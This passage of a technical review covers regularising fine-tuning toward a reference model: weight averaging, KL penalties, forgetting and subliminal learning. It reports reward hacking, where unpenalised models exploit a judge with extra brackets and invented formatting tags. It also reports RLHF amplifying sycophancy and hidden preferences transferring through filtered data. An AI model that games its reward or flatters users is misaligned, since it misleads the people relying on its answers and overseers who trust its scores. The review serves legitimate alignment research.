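The test also can't detect updates that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as catching both perpendicular and opposed updates. Reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses CΔW, so the cosine stays the same. A fine-tuning run that exactly undid the alignment training in a layer would get the same score as one that repeated it, and would normally pass. The good results may mean that benign fine-tuning seldom undoes alignment in this way, but harmful fine-tuning might, and a test that kept track of the sign would be safer there.

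### A risk formula for the average

The most explicit theory of how far to average comes from pretraining. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, mix a model's final weights with the mean of its last few saved versions. There is no aligned reference, and w is the share of that mean. Near the end of training, where the loss is roughly quadratic, the expected excess loss is

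R(w) = R(0) + w(lag − noise) + ½w²(‖A‖² + q).

The noise term is the random error that a little averaging removes, and the lag term is the cost of going back toward older weights while training is still making progress. A is the average distance between the final weights and the mean of the saved ones, and q is the variance of the random part of that distance. The best share is

w* = (noise − lag) / (‖A‖² + q), cut off at 0 and 1.

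In five runs of a model with 286 million parameters, giving the mean a share of w = 0.40 worked best among the values tried. Using the mean alone (w = 1) was worse than not averaging. The differences were consistent but tiny, under 0.001 bits per byte of text.

The derivation carries over to adaptation if we replace the mean of recent versions with a fixed reference. For one parameter, let A now be the average distance that training moves the model from the reference, m the average distance by which it ends up past the true optimum (negative if it stops short), and v the variance of the result. Then

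w* = (mA + v) / (A² + v).

When training reaches the optimum on average, m is zero and the formula reduces to the familiar v/(v + Δ²). The new term accounts for training that, on average, overshoots or stops short. Suppose the reference is at 0, the optimum is at 1, and v = 0.1. If training ends at 1 on average, the reference's best share is 0.09. If it overshoots to 1.2, the best share rises to 0.22. If it stops at 0.8, the formula gives a negative number, so the best share is zero. A short or cautious run has already anchored the model, and averaging as well only lowers task performance. Farn and colleagues noticed that their models did better before the end of training than at the end, so overshooting may also explain some of the task gains they found.

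Ousherovitch and Wang also conclude that a developer should choose the training schedule and the average together. Raising the final learning rate from 5% to 15% of its peak worsened the final weights by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the average by 0.0008, and the best share rose from 0.40 to 0.70. Wortsman and colleagues had seen something similar in CLIP, where averaging repaired the damage from a learning rate that was too high for ordinary fine-tuning. Training hard and averaging afterwards may therefore be better than training gently. But neither experiment measured refusals, which harder training will usually shift more as well.

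Separate shares for different parts of the model added little. Ousherovitch and Wang tried 290 rules, and the best one, with four groups of weights, supplied about 7% of the total gain. A single share supplied the rest. That result concerns one loss on one kind of data. Separate shares can help more when a developer cares about two losses that depend on different layers, as in SafeMERGE.

### Refusing without recognising

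Most of these experiments judge an averaged model by how often it refuses. Choudhary and colleagues give a reason to measure more. They trained two versions of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two in equal shares by several methods, including TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicting signs, and DARE-TIES, which first drops changes at random. All figures are percentages.

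| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Straight average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All the merged models kept the ability to refuse but lost the ability to grade. The two sets of weight changes were almost exactly perpendicular, so they didn't cancel each other. The refusal changes were four to five times as large in every layer, partly because the refusal model was trained on 262,000 examples and the grading model on only 9,000. A straight average halves both sets of changes, which may leave the refusal changes large enough to trigger a refusal but the grading changes too small to produce a grade. Size can't fully explain the result, though, because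 when Choudhary and colleagues cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the straight average still graded only 10.5% correctly, and refusals fell to 58.8%.

Guessing at random would score about 25% on a four-level scale, so a score below 1% suggests that the merged models were mostly failing to give a grade, perhaps because they refused, rather than misjudging the prompts. They may still have represented the difference internally, as the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues examined did. The experiment also differs from anchoring in that neither of the models being averaged was the reference, and grading was a new skill that the original model lacked, so it doesn't show that averaging with an aligned reference impairs judgement.

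A refusal score can mislead someone choosing between merged models. DARE-TIES refuses the most jailbreaks of any merge in the table, but it also refuses 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model, and almost never gives a correct grade.

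## KL penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy, so a shortage of examples is no longer the main source of error. The reward can be wrong, and training then moves the model toward answers whose reward is too high. A KL penalty limits that movement but can't correct the reward.

### The best policy under a penalty

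Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*. For one prompt, let r(y) be the reward for answer y. Training maximises

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_θ₀).

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of which policy is best if training could set the probability of every answer freely. Define

π\*(y) = π_θ₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

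KL(π ‖ π\*) = ln Z − E_π[ r(y) ]/β + KL(π ‖ π_θ₀),

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π\*. The best policy is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled.

Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1 and the only alternative earns 0. The table shows the rewarded answer's final probability for two starting probabilities.

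| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 | 0.000003 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 0.02 |

The exponential makes the result very sensitive to β. At β = 0.005, the value Elcock and colleagues used in the RLVR runs that drifted so little, it multiplies the odds by about 10⁸⁷. A penalty this weak allows almost any change that raises the reward, so something else must have kept those models close to their references.

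### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that π\* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, and e^(r/β) is the likelihood, the strength of the evidence that an answer is good. In the example with β = 0.25, the prior odds of the rewarded answer are 1 to 9 and the evidence favours it by 55 to 1. The posterior odds are therefore 55 to 9, a probability of 0.86.

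On this reading, β reflects how much the developer trusts the reward. In the supervised case, the best anchor weakened as examples accumulated, but here r/β does not depend on the number of prompts, so collecting more of them does not automatically loosen the anchor.

The prior also determines which policy is optimal when several earn the same reward. When an automatic check gives every correct answer a reward of 1, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that varies its answers. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, π\* approaches the reference restricted to correct answers. If the reference gives the three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, these become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, in the same proportions. Training with a check that tests only the final number in a maths solution would then preserve the reference's other tendencies, such as preferring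 a polite explanation to a rude one.

A real network can't reach this ideal exactly, and when β is very small, a quite different policy can score higher. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the same example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the three answers in proportion, and the other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second has a higher J whenever β is below about 0.064. Dymetman offers this as an explanation for why RLVR often makes models better at a single attempt but worse when they get many attempts at the same problem.

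### Errors that more data do not remove

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) emerged mainly for problems that are hard to specify (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward. These scores are a proxy for what people want, and they contain errors.

Errors in a reward model don't average out the way sampling noise does in the one-parameter theory, because training favors the highest-scoring answers. Among 1,000 equally good answers whose scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the average error is about zero, but the highest-scoring answer has an error of about 3.2 standard deviations. Training longer on the same reward model only finds that answer more reliably.

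These errors don't always make the model worse. Suppose that under the reference, true quality and error are independent normal variables with variance 1, and the proxy reward r is their sum. Multiplying the reference's probabilities by e^(r/β) then raises average quality and average error by 1/β each. At β = 0.5, the proxy rises by 4 and true quality by 2. Weakening the penalty therefore still improves the model, even though half of the proxy's gain is error.

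In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. Wang, Liu and Blanchet summarise the results in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*. The independent-errors model can't produce the fall without a further assumption, such as that the reward model becomes less accurate on answers unlike the ones it learned from. That loss of accuracy is the usual argument for a KL penalty, which keeps the policy where the reward model is still fairly accurate.

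### When KL gives no protection

A small KL divergence limits how often the model's behaviour changes, but not how large a reward it can gain from a rare change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference, yet are no more useful than it. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error gets larger.

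When rewards are heavy-tailed, the average reward can rise a lot with little KL divergence. Suppose the probability of a reward above t under the reference falls as t⁻³, and we replace one answer in a thousand with an answer whose reward exceeds a million. The average reward rises by about 1,000, but the KL divergence is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹⁸), or about 0.04. If these huge rewards are errors, the model has not improved, since the other 999 answers in a thousand are unchanged. If the tail instead fell as e^(−t), the same rise in reward would require a KL divergence of about 993.

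In the heavy-tailed case, Z is infinite for every positive β, so the formula for π\* no longer defines a policy and no penalty strength is enough. Kwa and colleagues found, however, that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails. Rewards of 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, so this particular failure does not occur in ordinary RLVR.

### A stronger penalty does not correct the reward

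Even a well-behaved reward can favour the wrong answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief. For a large β, they show that the rate of any behaviour changes by approximately

Cov( behaviour, reward ) / β,

where the covariance is measured on the reference's own answers. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The penalty changes the size of the shift, but the reward determines its direction.

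Suppose the reference agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than a correction. Under the optimal policy, the rate of agreement is:

| β | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 30% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

Any finite KL penalty leaves the model worse than the reference, so the best penalty is an infinite one, which prevents all learning. A confident reference helps more. If the reference agreed only 0.1% of the time, training at β = 0.25 would raise that rate to just 0.7%.

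Results from mild training can also be misleading about stronger training. Shapira and colleagues show that a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction of the change in sycophancy as β falls. A short run may therefore reduce sycophancy even though a longer run with the same reward would increase it.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, using the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising. Wang, Liu and Blanchet also prefer to change the reward. They argue that keeping a policy near its reference suppresses valuable improvements and hides the question of what the objective should be. Their method limits how far the policy could fall short of the best policy in hindsight if the reward were wrong by a bounded amount. With no KL penalty in the objective, it reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO,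 a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They still use KL to track how far the policy has moved from the reference and to decide how much reward error to allow for.

### RL's Razor

Models trained with RLVR stay close to their references even though the penalty is often too weak to matter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose that the training method itself keeps them close. Reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. An answer the model would never give can't earn a reward, so training mostly makes some of its existing answers more common. SFT, by contrast, can pull the model toward answers from any source, however unlike its own.

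They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and code. As the new skill improved, scores on these tests hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply for the models trained on maths.

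To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues used a network small enough to train to completion many times. They first trained it to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies were equally correct. They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting on the clothes, using one measure of change at a time. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect fit.

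| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(reference ‖ adapted) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(adapted ‖ reference) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Distance in weights, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Distance in activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In the language models, the fit for KL(reference ‖ adapted) was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. The low figure for Fisher-weighted distance counts against EWC, which penalises that distance.

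Two further experiments support the explanation. In the small network, SFT on the correct labels closest to the reference's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the training target mattered more than the algorithm. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples behaved like SFT. Learning from wrong answers therefore does not explain why the old skills were preserved.

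Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the correct policy closest to the reference. In the simplest case, this policy is Dymetman's restricted reference, and training reaches it without any penalty. Dymetman stresses that an unpenalised objective gives every correct policy the same score. Both claims can be true, because the training process can still lead to one correct policy rather than another.

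But that path need not lead to the closest policy. The theorem treats training as a series of exact projections, and ordinary gradient steps can behave differently even in a model with one adjustable score per answer. If two correct answers start at probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 and a wrong one at 0.7, the closest correct policy keeps the 2 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. Gradient steps favour the more probable correct answer, and by the time 99% of answers are correct the ratio is about 14 to 1. On-policy training may therefore stay closer to the reference than SFT does without keeping the reference's balance among correct answers.

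### Later evidence on the forgetting law

The finding that reinforcement learning forgets less has held up better than the explanation for it. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight model. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's gain on the new task and its average loss on other tasks, in percentage points.

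| New task | SFT: gain / loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain / loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

The other tasks included two safety tests, so this is some evidence about values. But the average combines them with maths and general knowledge, so it could fail to show a fall in refusals.

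The same group tested whether KL explains the difference. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forgetting and KL(reference ‖ adapted) on the new task was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. KL was an especially poor guide to forgetting across different tasks. One Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained on arithmetic puzzles with GRPO reached a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points elsewhere, while another trained on general knowledge with SFT reached a KL of only 3.0 and lost 14.0 points.

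That second model learned from correct answers written by the original Qwen. With unlimited data, such training should lead to the restricted reference, which is the fully correct policy closest to the original model. Yet models trained this way often forgot severely, and a Llama model with 1 billion weights moved by 39.3 on the same task. Sampling noise is the likely cause, since each prompt had at most five answers and training went over them twice. Using fresh answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting. Starting close to the reference is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting if the model then overfits a fixed sample.

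Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found still less consistency when they taught two models new facts from documents. Across eight combinations of model, dataset and test, the correlation between KL and forgetting ranged from +0.54 to −0.55, and three were negative. Each correlation rests on only six training runs, and with so few points it must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance, so the negative values are weak evidence of a reversal. The runs also used variants of fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest that KL on the new task is not a reliable measure of forgetting in every setting.

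There is a theoretical reason for the inconsistency. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the change in average reward on an old task is at most

B √( HD/2 ),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the number of tokens in an answer and D is the average KL divergence per token. The catch is that D must be measured on the old task. For 200-token answers and rewards between 0 and 1, a D of 0.0001 guarantees a fall of no more than 0.1, while a D of 0.01 guarantees nothing. KL on the new task can stand in for D only if the new prompts are close enough to the old ones. Support tickets and requests for help with a bank robbery may not be.

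Distance matters in simpler models too. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) represents old and new behaviour as two separate peaks in one distribution. SFT on new data alone reaches its optimum only when the old peak has vanished, whereas an objective like penalised reinforcement learning's barely disturbs the old peak if the two peaks hardly overlap. This result assumes that the target explicitly includes the old behaviour. In a similar simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues, a model trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new target was far from its starting point.

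### Why some developers dropped the penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the KL penalty, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it to stabilise training. The argument for removing it is that an exact check, unlike a reward model, stays reliable as the model's answers change, so the penalty only slows learning. Dymetman describes a related argument, that the penalty is too conservative for models that must learn long chains of reasoning.

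Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues show when this argument works. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, rewarding answers judged correct by either an exact check or another small language model. The KL penalty used β = 0.05. All figures are percentages of correct answers on new problems.

| Reward and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
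| Exact check, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Exact check, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy or made almost no difference when answers were checked exactly. When a judge scored them instead, the larger model nearly stopped solving problems if it had no penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw unpenalised models exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. They did not tune the penalty's strength, β, for these tasks, so a weaker penalty might have lowered accuracy less under the exact check.

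Removing the KL penalty may not cause much more forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared training with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0), and found a similar trade-off between new and old tasks in every case except Llama models trained to follow instructions. A modest penalty would add little if on-policy training already keeps a model close to its reference.

Ackermann and colleagues also found that *gradient regularisation* protects against the judge's mistakes better than KL does. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a tiny change in the weights would change the score a lot. It raised accuracy with the judge to 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger one, and it also did best with the exact check. But the method uses no reference model, so a developer who replaces KL with it loses direct protection for aligned behaviour that the reward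 doesn't measure.

### Moving the reference during training

A penalty toward a fixed reference becomes a growing burden as training proceeds, because the distance already travelled keeps counting against the model. A *reference reset* removes this burden by copying the current model and using the copy as the new reference. Ackermann and colleagues compared three arrangements on a task of summarising Reddit posts:

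- a fixed penalty toward the original model
- a weakening penalty toward the original model, with strength β/i in stage i
- a constant penalty with a reset every 200 steps.

A gold reward model judged how often each summary beat a human-written one.

| Model | Fixed penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 54.1% | 70.2% |
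| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smaller Pythia model, the weakening penalty did better than a fixed penalty but not as well as resets. The advantage of resets did not carry over consistently to general instructions. On these, the fixed penalty won 27.6% of comparisons and resets won 27.1% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In a model with 3 billion, the fixed penalty won 52.8% and resets won 49.2%.

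In theory, resets and a weakening penalty should lead to the same place. Each stage multiplies the previous policy by e^(r/β), so after k complete stages the policy is proportional to

π_θ₀(y) e^(kr/β),

which is the optimum of a single run at β/k. In the opening example, a rewarded answer that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.23 after one stage at β = 1, 0.86 after four and 0.9996 after ten. These match single runs at β = 1, 0.25 and 0.1. Since the real results differed, Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets change the route that training takes, leading it to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate.

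In the Bayesian reading, resetting the reference counts the same evidence repeatedly. A posterior normally becomes the next prior when new evidence arrives, but each reset applies the same reward again, so after ten stages the same evidence has been counted ten times. If the reward slightly favours flattery, each stage makes the model more flattering, and the result becomes the reference for the next stage.

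After the first reset, the anchor is no longer the aligned model. Over the first four stages in the example, KL(adapted ‖ reference) never exceeds 0.12 when measured from the latest reference, but it reaches 1.58 when measured from the original. A developer who watches only the penalty would see four small steps and miss the total change. The fixed and weakening penalties both keep the original as their reference, although the weakening one eventually allows just as much movement.

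Resets may still be a good way to control errors in a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and answers, not refusals or honesty, so their results don't show how much aligned behaviour survives. A developer who wants to control reward errors and preserve aligned behaviour could reset the reference on task prompts and keep a second penalty toward the original model on safety prompts, where the bound from *RL Forgets!* requires the distance to be small. The second penalty would need its own strength, because a developer can't tell from the task reward how far refusals should move.

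## Where anchoring does not protect values

An anchor limits how far a model moves from its reference, but the model can stay close and still pick up an unwanted trait. In some experiments, a stronger anchor made the trait more likely to appear. An anchor also preserves any flaws the reference already had.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, a model acquires a preference from seemingly unrelated data. The researchers tell a *teacher* model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. A *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists with ordinary SFT. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

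*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a preference can pass from teacher to student through numbers. The instruction to favour an animal shifts the teacher's internal activations in a nearly constant direction, much as a steering vector would, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to predict those numbers learns a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues added the student's shift to the untrained model, that model also favoured the animal. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the effect.

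### Regularisation that amplifies the trait

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that an anchor can amplify this transfer, even though the student has to move away from its reference to acquire the preference. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, with 25,800 number lists. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named it 87% of the time. Transfer fell steadily as the rank rose from 1 to 256.

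They then trained high-rank students on 10,000 lists, with and without a penalty that pulls the adapter's weights toward zero and therefore pulls the model toward its reference. An L2 penalty shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step, while an L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from each weight's size until it reaches zero.

| Student | Names the cat |
|---|---|
| Rank 8, no penalty | 62% |
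| Rank 128, no penalty | 0% |
| Rank 128, L1 penalty | 80% |
| Rank 128, L2 penalty | 78% |
| Rank 256, L1 penalty | 71% |
| Rank 256, L2 penalty | 79% |

The table gives single runs, but repeats of the penalised runs with other seeds gave similar results.

More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank tested acquired the preference, as did a fully fine-tuned student. Training on 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at high ranks, so the number of different examples mattered more than the number of training steps.

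Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in *phantom transfer*, where the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes any answer that hints at the teacher's preference. When the teacher favoured Catholicism, an L2 penalty raised transfer to a rank-256 student from 26% to 52%. Under full fine-tuning, L2-SP, which penalises distance from the original weights, raised transfer less, from 14% to 21%.

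### A larger β in preference training

The third setting uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers where one is preferred. For each pair, let Δ_θ be the log-probability that the model gives the preferred answer minus the log-probability that it gives the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same difference for the reference. DPO minimises

−ln σ( β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

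This loss comes from the KL-penalised objective in the previous section, with the same β, but needs no separate reward model. To raise σ to 0.9, the model must increase its margin over the reference by 2.2/β. That is 55 at β = 0.04, 14 at β = 0.16 and 3.4 at β = 0.64, so a larger β lets the model fit the same preferences with a smaller change.

Feng and colleagues selected pairs from public preference datasets, choosing those where telling a model to love owls would make it favor the preferred answer more strongly. They trained a small OLMo model on these pairs and counted how many of its short stories contained owls. Strengthening the anchor by raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the count at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Raising β to 0.64 reversed some or all of the increase, while accuracy on new preference pairs kept improving. A developer who stopped at 0.16 would have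 wrongly concluded that a stronger anchor only increases the unwanted trait.

### How much depends on the learning rate

An earlier paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Its experiments used one learning rate for all ranks, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. Their results with large datasets also show that LoRA isn't necessary for the effect.

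However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer, as long as the student still wrote coherently. A developer would more likely choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. At that rate, transfer of the preference for cats or dolphins still fell as rank increased, but students learned little of the preference for owls or dogs at any rank. In phantom transfer, the choice of rate hardly mattered. The 87% figure therefore shows what can happen at an unfavourable setting and may not be typical.

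Tuning the learning rate also complicates the claim that regularisation causes the transfer. A low rank doesn't limit the size of an update, so a rank-1 student trained at a high learning rate may end up further from the reference than a rank-256 student trained at a low one. The comparison across ranks therefore doesn't hold distance from the reference fixed.

The system prompt also affects whether an acquired trait appears. Nief and colleagues trained a rank-32 student on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. A safety test could miss an acquired trait if its system prompt differs from the one used in training.

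### Is the trait a simple solution?

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions and that the hidden preference is one. Their analysis of the weight updates gives this some support. The L2 penalty concentrated the rank-256 update into the equivalent of 1.6 directions per matrix, and keeping only the largest direction preserved the preference. A more complex trait, answering in French if a question contained a female name, transferred most strongly at ranks 3 to 8 instead of rank 1. But a low-rank update isn't necessary for transfer, because a student fully fine-tuned on a million lists acquired a preference for owls through an update spread over about 1,900 directions.

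A small calculation shows how a limit on size could favour the trait. Suppose each of n training examples requires the output to change by 1. The student can use one shared weight s, which also changes its favourite animal, or a separate weight m_i that memorises example i and is ten times as effective. To fit every example exactly, it needs

s + 10m_i = 1 for every i.

Many combinations satisfy this. The one with the smallest squared distance from the reference has s = n/(n + 100).

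| Examples | Squared distance if the student only memorises | Squared distance if it uses only s | s in the smallest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |

Memorising a thousand examples doesn't change the student's favourite animal, but it moves the weights much further than learning the trait does, so a penalty on distance favours the trait. Repeating old examples doesn't increase the distance that memorising requires. If the penalty has strength λ and the errors are summed over examples, s becomes n/(n + 100 + λ). At λ = 10,000 and n = 1,000, s falls back to 0.09, because a strong enough penalty blocks both solutions.

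The L2 penalty on an adapter favours a few directions even more than this suggests. It applies to A and B separately, and for a given update BA, the minimum of ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² is twice the sum of the update's singular values, which are the sizes of its independent patterns. The minimum is 2 for an update with one pattern of size 1, but 20 for an update of the same overall size spread over 100 patterns of size 0.1. L2-SP penalises both updates equally, which may be why it raised transfer so little under full fine-tuning. The results are therefore stronger evidence against anchors that favour a few directions than against penalties on distance in general.

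### Why this fits shrinkage theory

Shrinkage reduces the error in estimating θ*, the weights that would do best on the task with unlimited data. In subliminal learning, the task is to imitate a teacher that loves cats, so θ* includes the love of cats. An anchor of the right strength removes noise and brings the student closer to the teacher, including its love of cats. The theory has no term for whether that trait is wanted.

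Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, measured this directly. They gave the teacher its preference through a known steering vector and trained only a matching vector in the student. Take a direction with curvature h, in which the teacher's vector has size δ. After k steps at learning rate η on N tokens, the expected squared error is about

(1 − ηh)^(2k) δ² + [1 − (1 − ηh)^k]² / (Nh).

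The first term is the squared bias, which falls as the student approaches the teacher. The second is the variance, which grows as the student fits random variation in the numbers the teacher sampled. With 500 lists, the total error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. Each time the dataset doubled, up to 8,000 lists, the best stopping point came later, at 190, 330, 560 and 880 steps. Stopping early therefore helped the student recover the hidden trait more accurately when the dataset was small.

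Chen, Ding and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities instead of single sampled numbers, which removes the sampling noise. A few hundred lists were then enough to recover the vector almost exactly. They trained one vector and left the model's weights frozen, so the same explanation may not hold for LoRA or full fine-tuning.

The distance a model moves from its reference is also a poor measure of how much its values change, because a few directions can matter far more than the rest. Fine-tuning can change a preference that depends on one of those directions while keeping the model within a very tight limit on distance.

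### KL penalties that removed the trait

Other experiments found that an anchor suppressed hidden traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes *liminal training*, which adds a penalty on KL(reference ‖ adapted), measured on the training answers. The coefficient λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero.

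The tests covered five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In the number experiments, ordinary training raised the average probability of naming the teacher's preferred animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. When teachers with such preferences wrote solutions to maths problems instead, the increases were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Maths accuracy improved by an average of 23.0 points with ordinary training and 22.2 with liminal training, though Llama-3-8B gained 7.3 points less with liminal training.

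They also trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions written in French, then asked it questions in English. The unwanted trait was plainly visible in this training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Answers in French | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| No penalty | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| KL throughout | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| KL in the first pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |
| Liminal training | 5.5 | 51.8 |
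| KL in the last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |

An early penalty preserved much more of the maths learning than a constant or late one. The French column averages over all of training, so it is less useful for comparing schedules. A late penalty scores poorly for the passes before it began, even if the final model answers in English.

Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why the protection lasts after the penalty fades. It may not last for every trait, since the narrowly misaligned models that Soligo and colleagues trained soon became broadly misaligned once the KL penalty was removed. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to test the protection on misalignment, but could not reliably transfer misalignment to their students.

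### Which explanations the evidence can separate

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways at once.

| | Feng and colleagues | Yanagisawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the anchor limits | Adapter rank, adapter weights or DPO margins | Token probabilities on the training answers |
| Strength | Tuned for the most transfer | λ = 1, falling to zero |
| When it acts | Throughout training | Mainly at the start |
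| Trait without the anchor | Almost absent in the high-rank students | Usually present |
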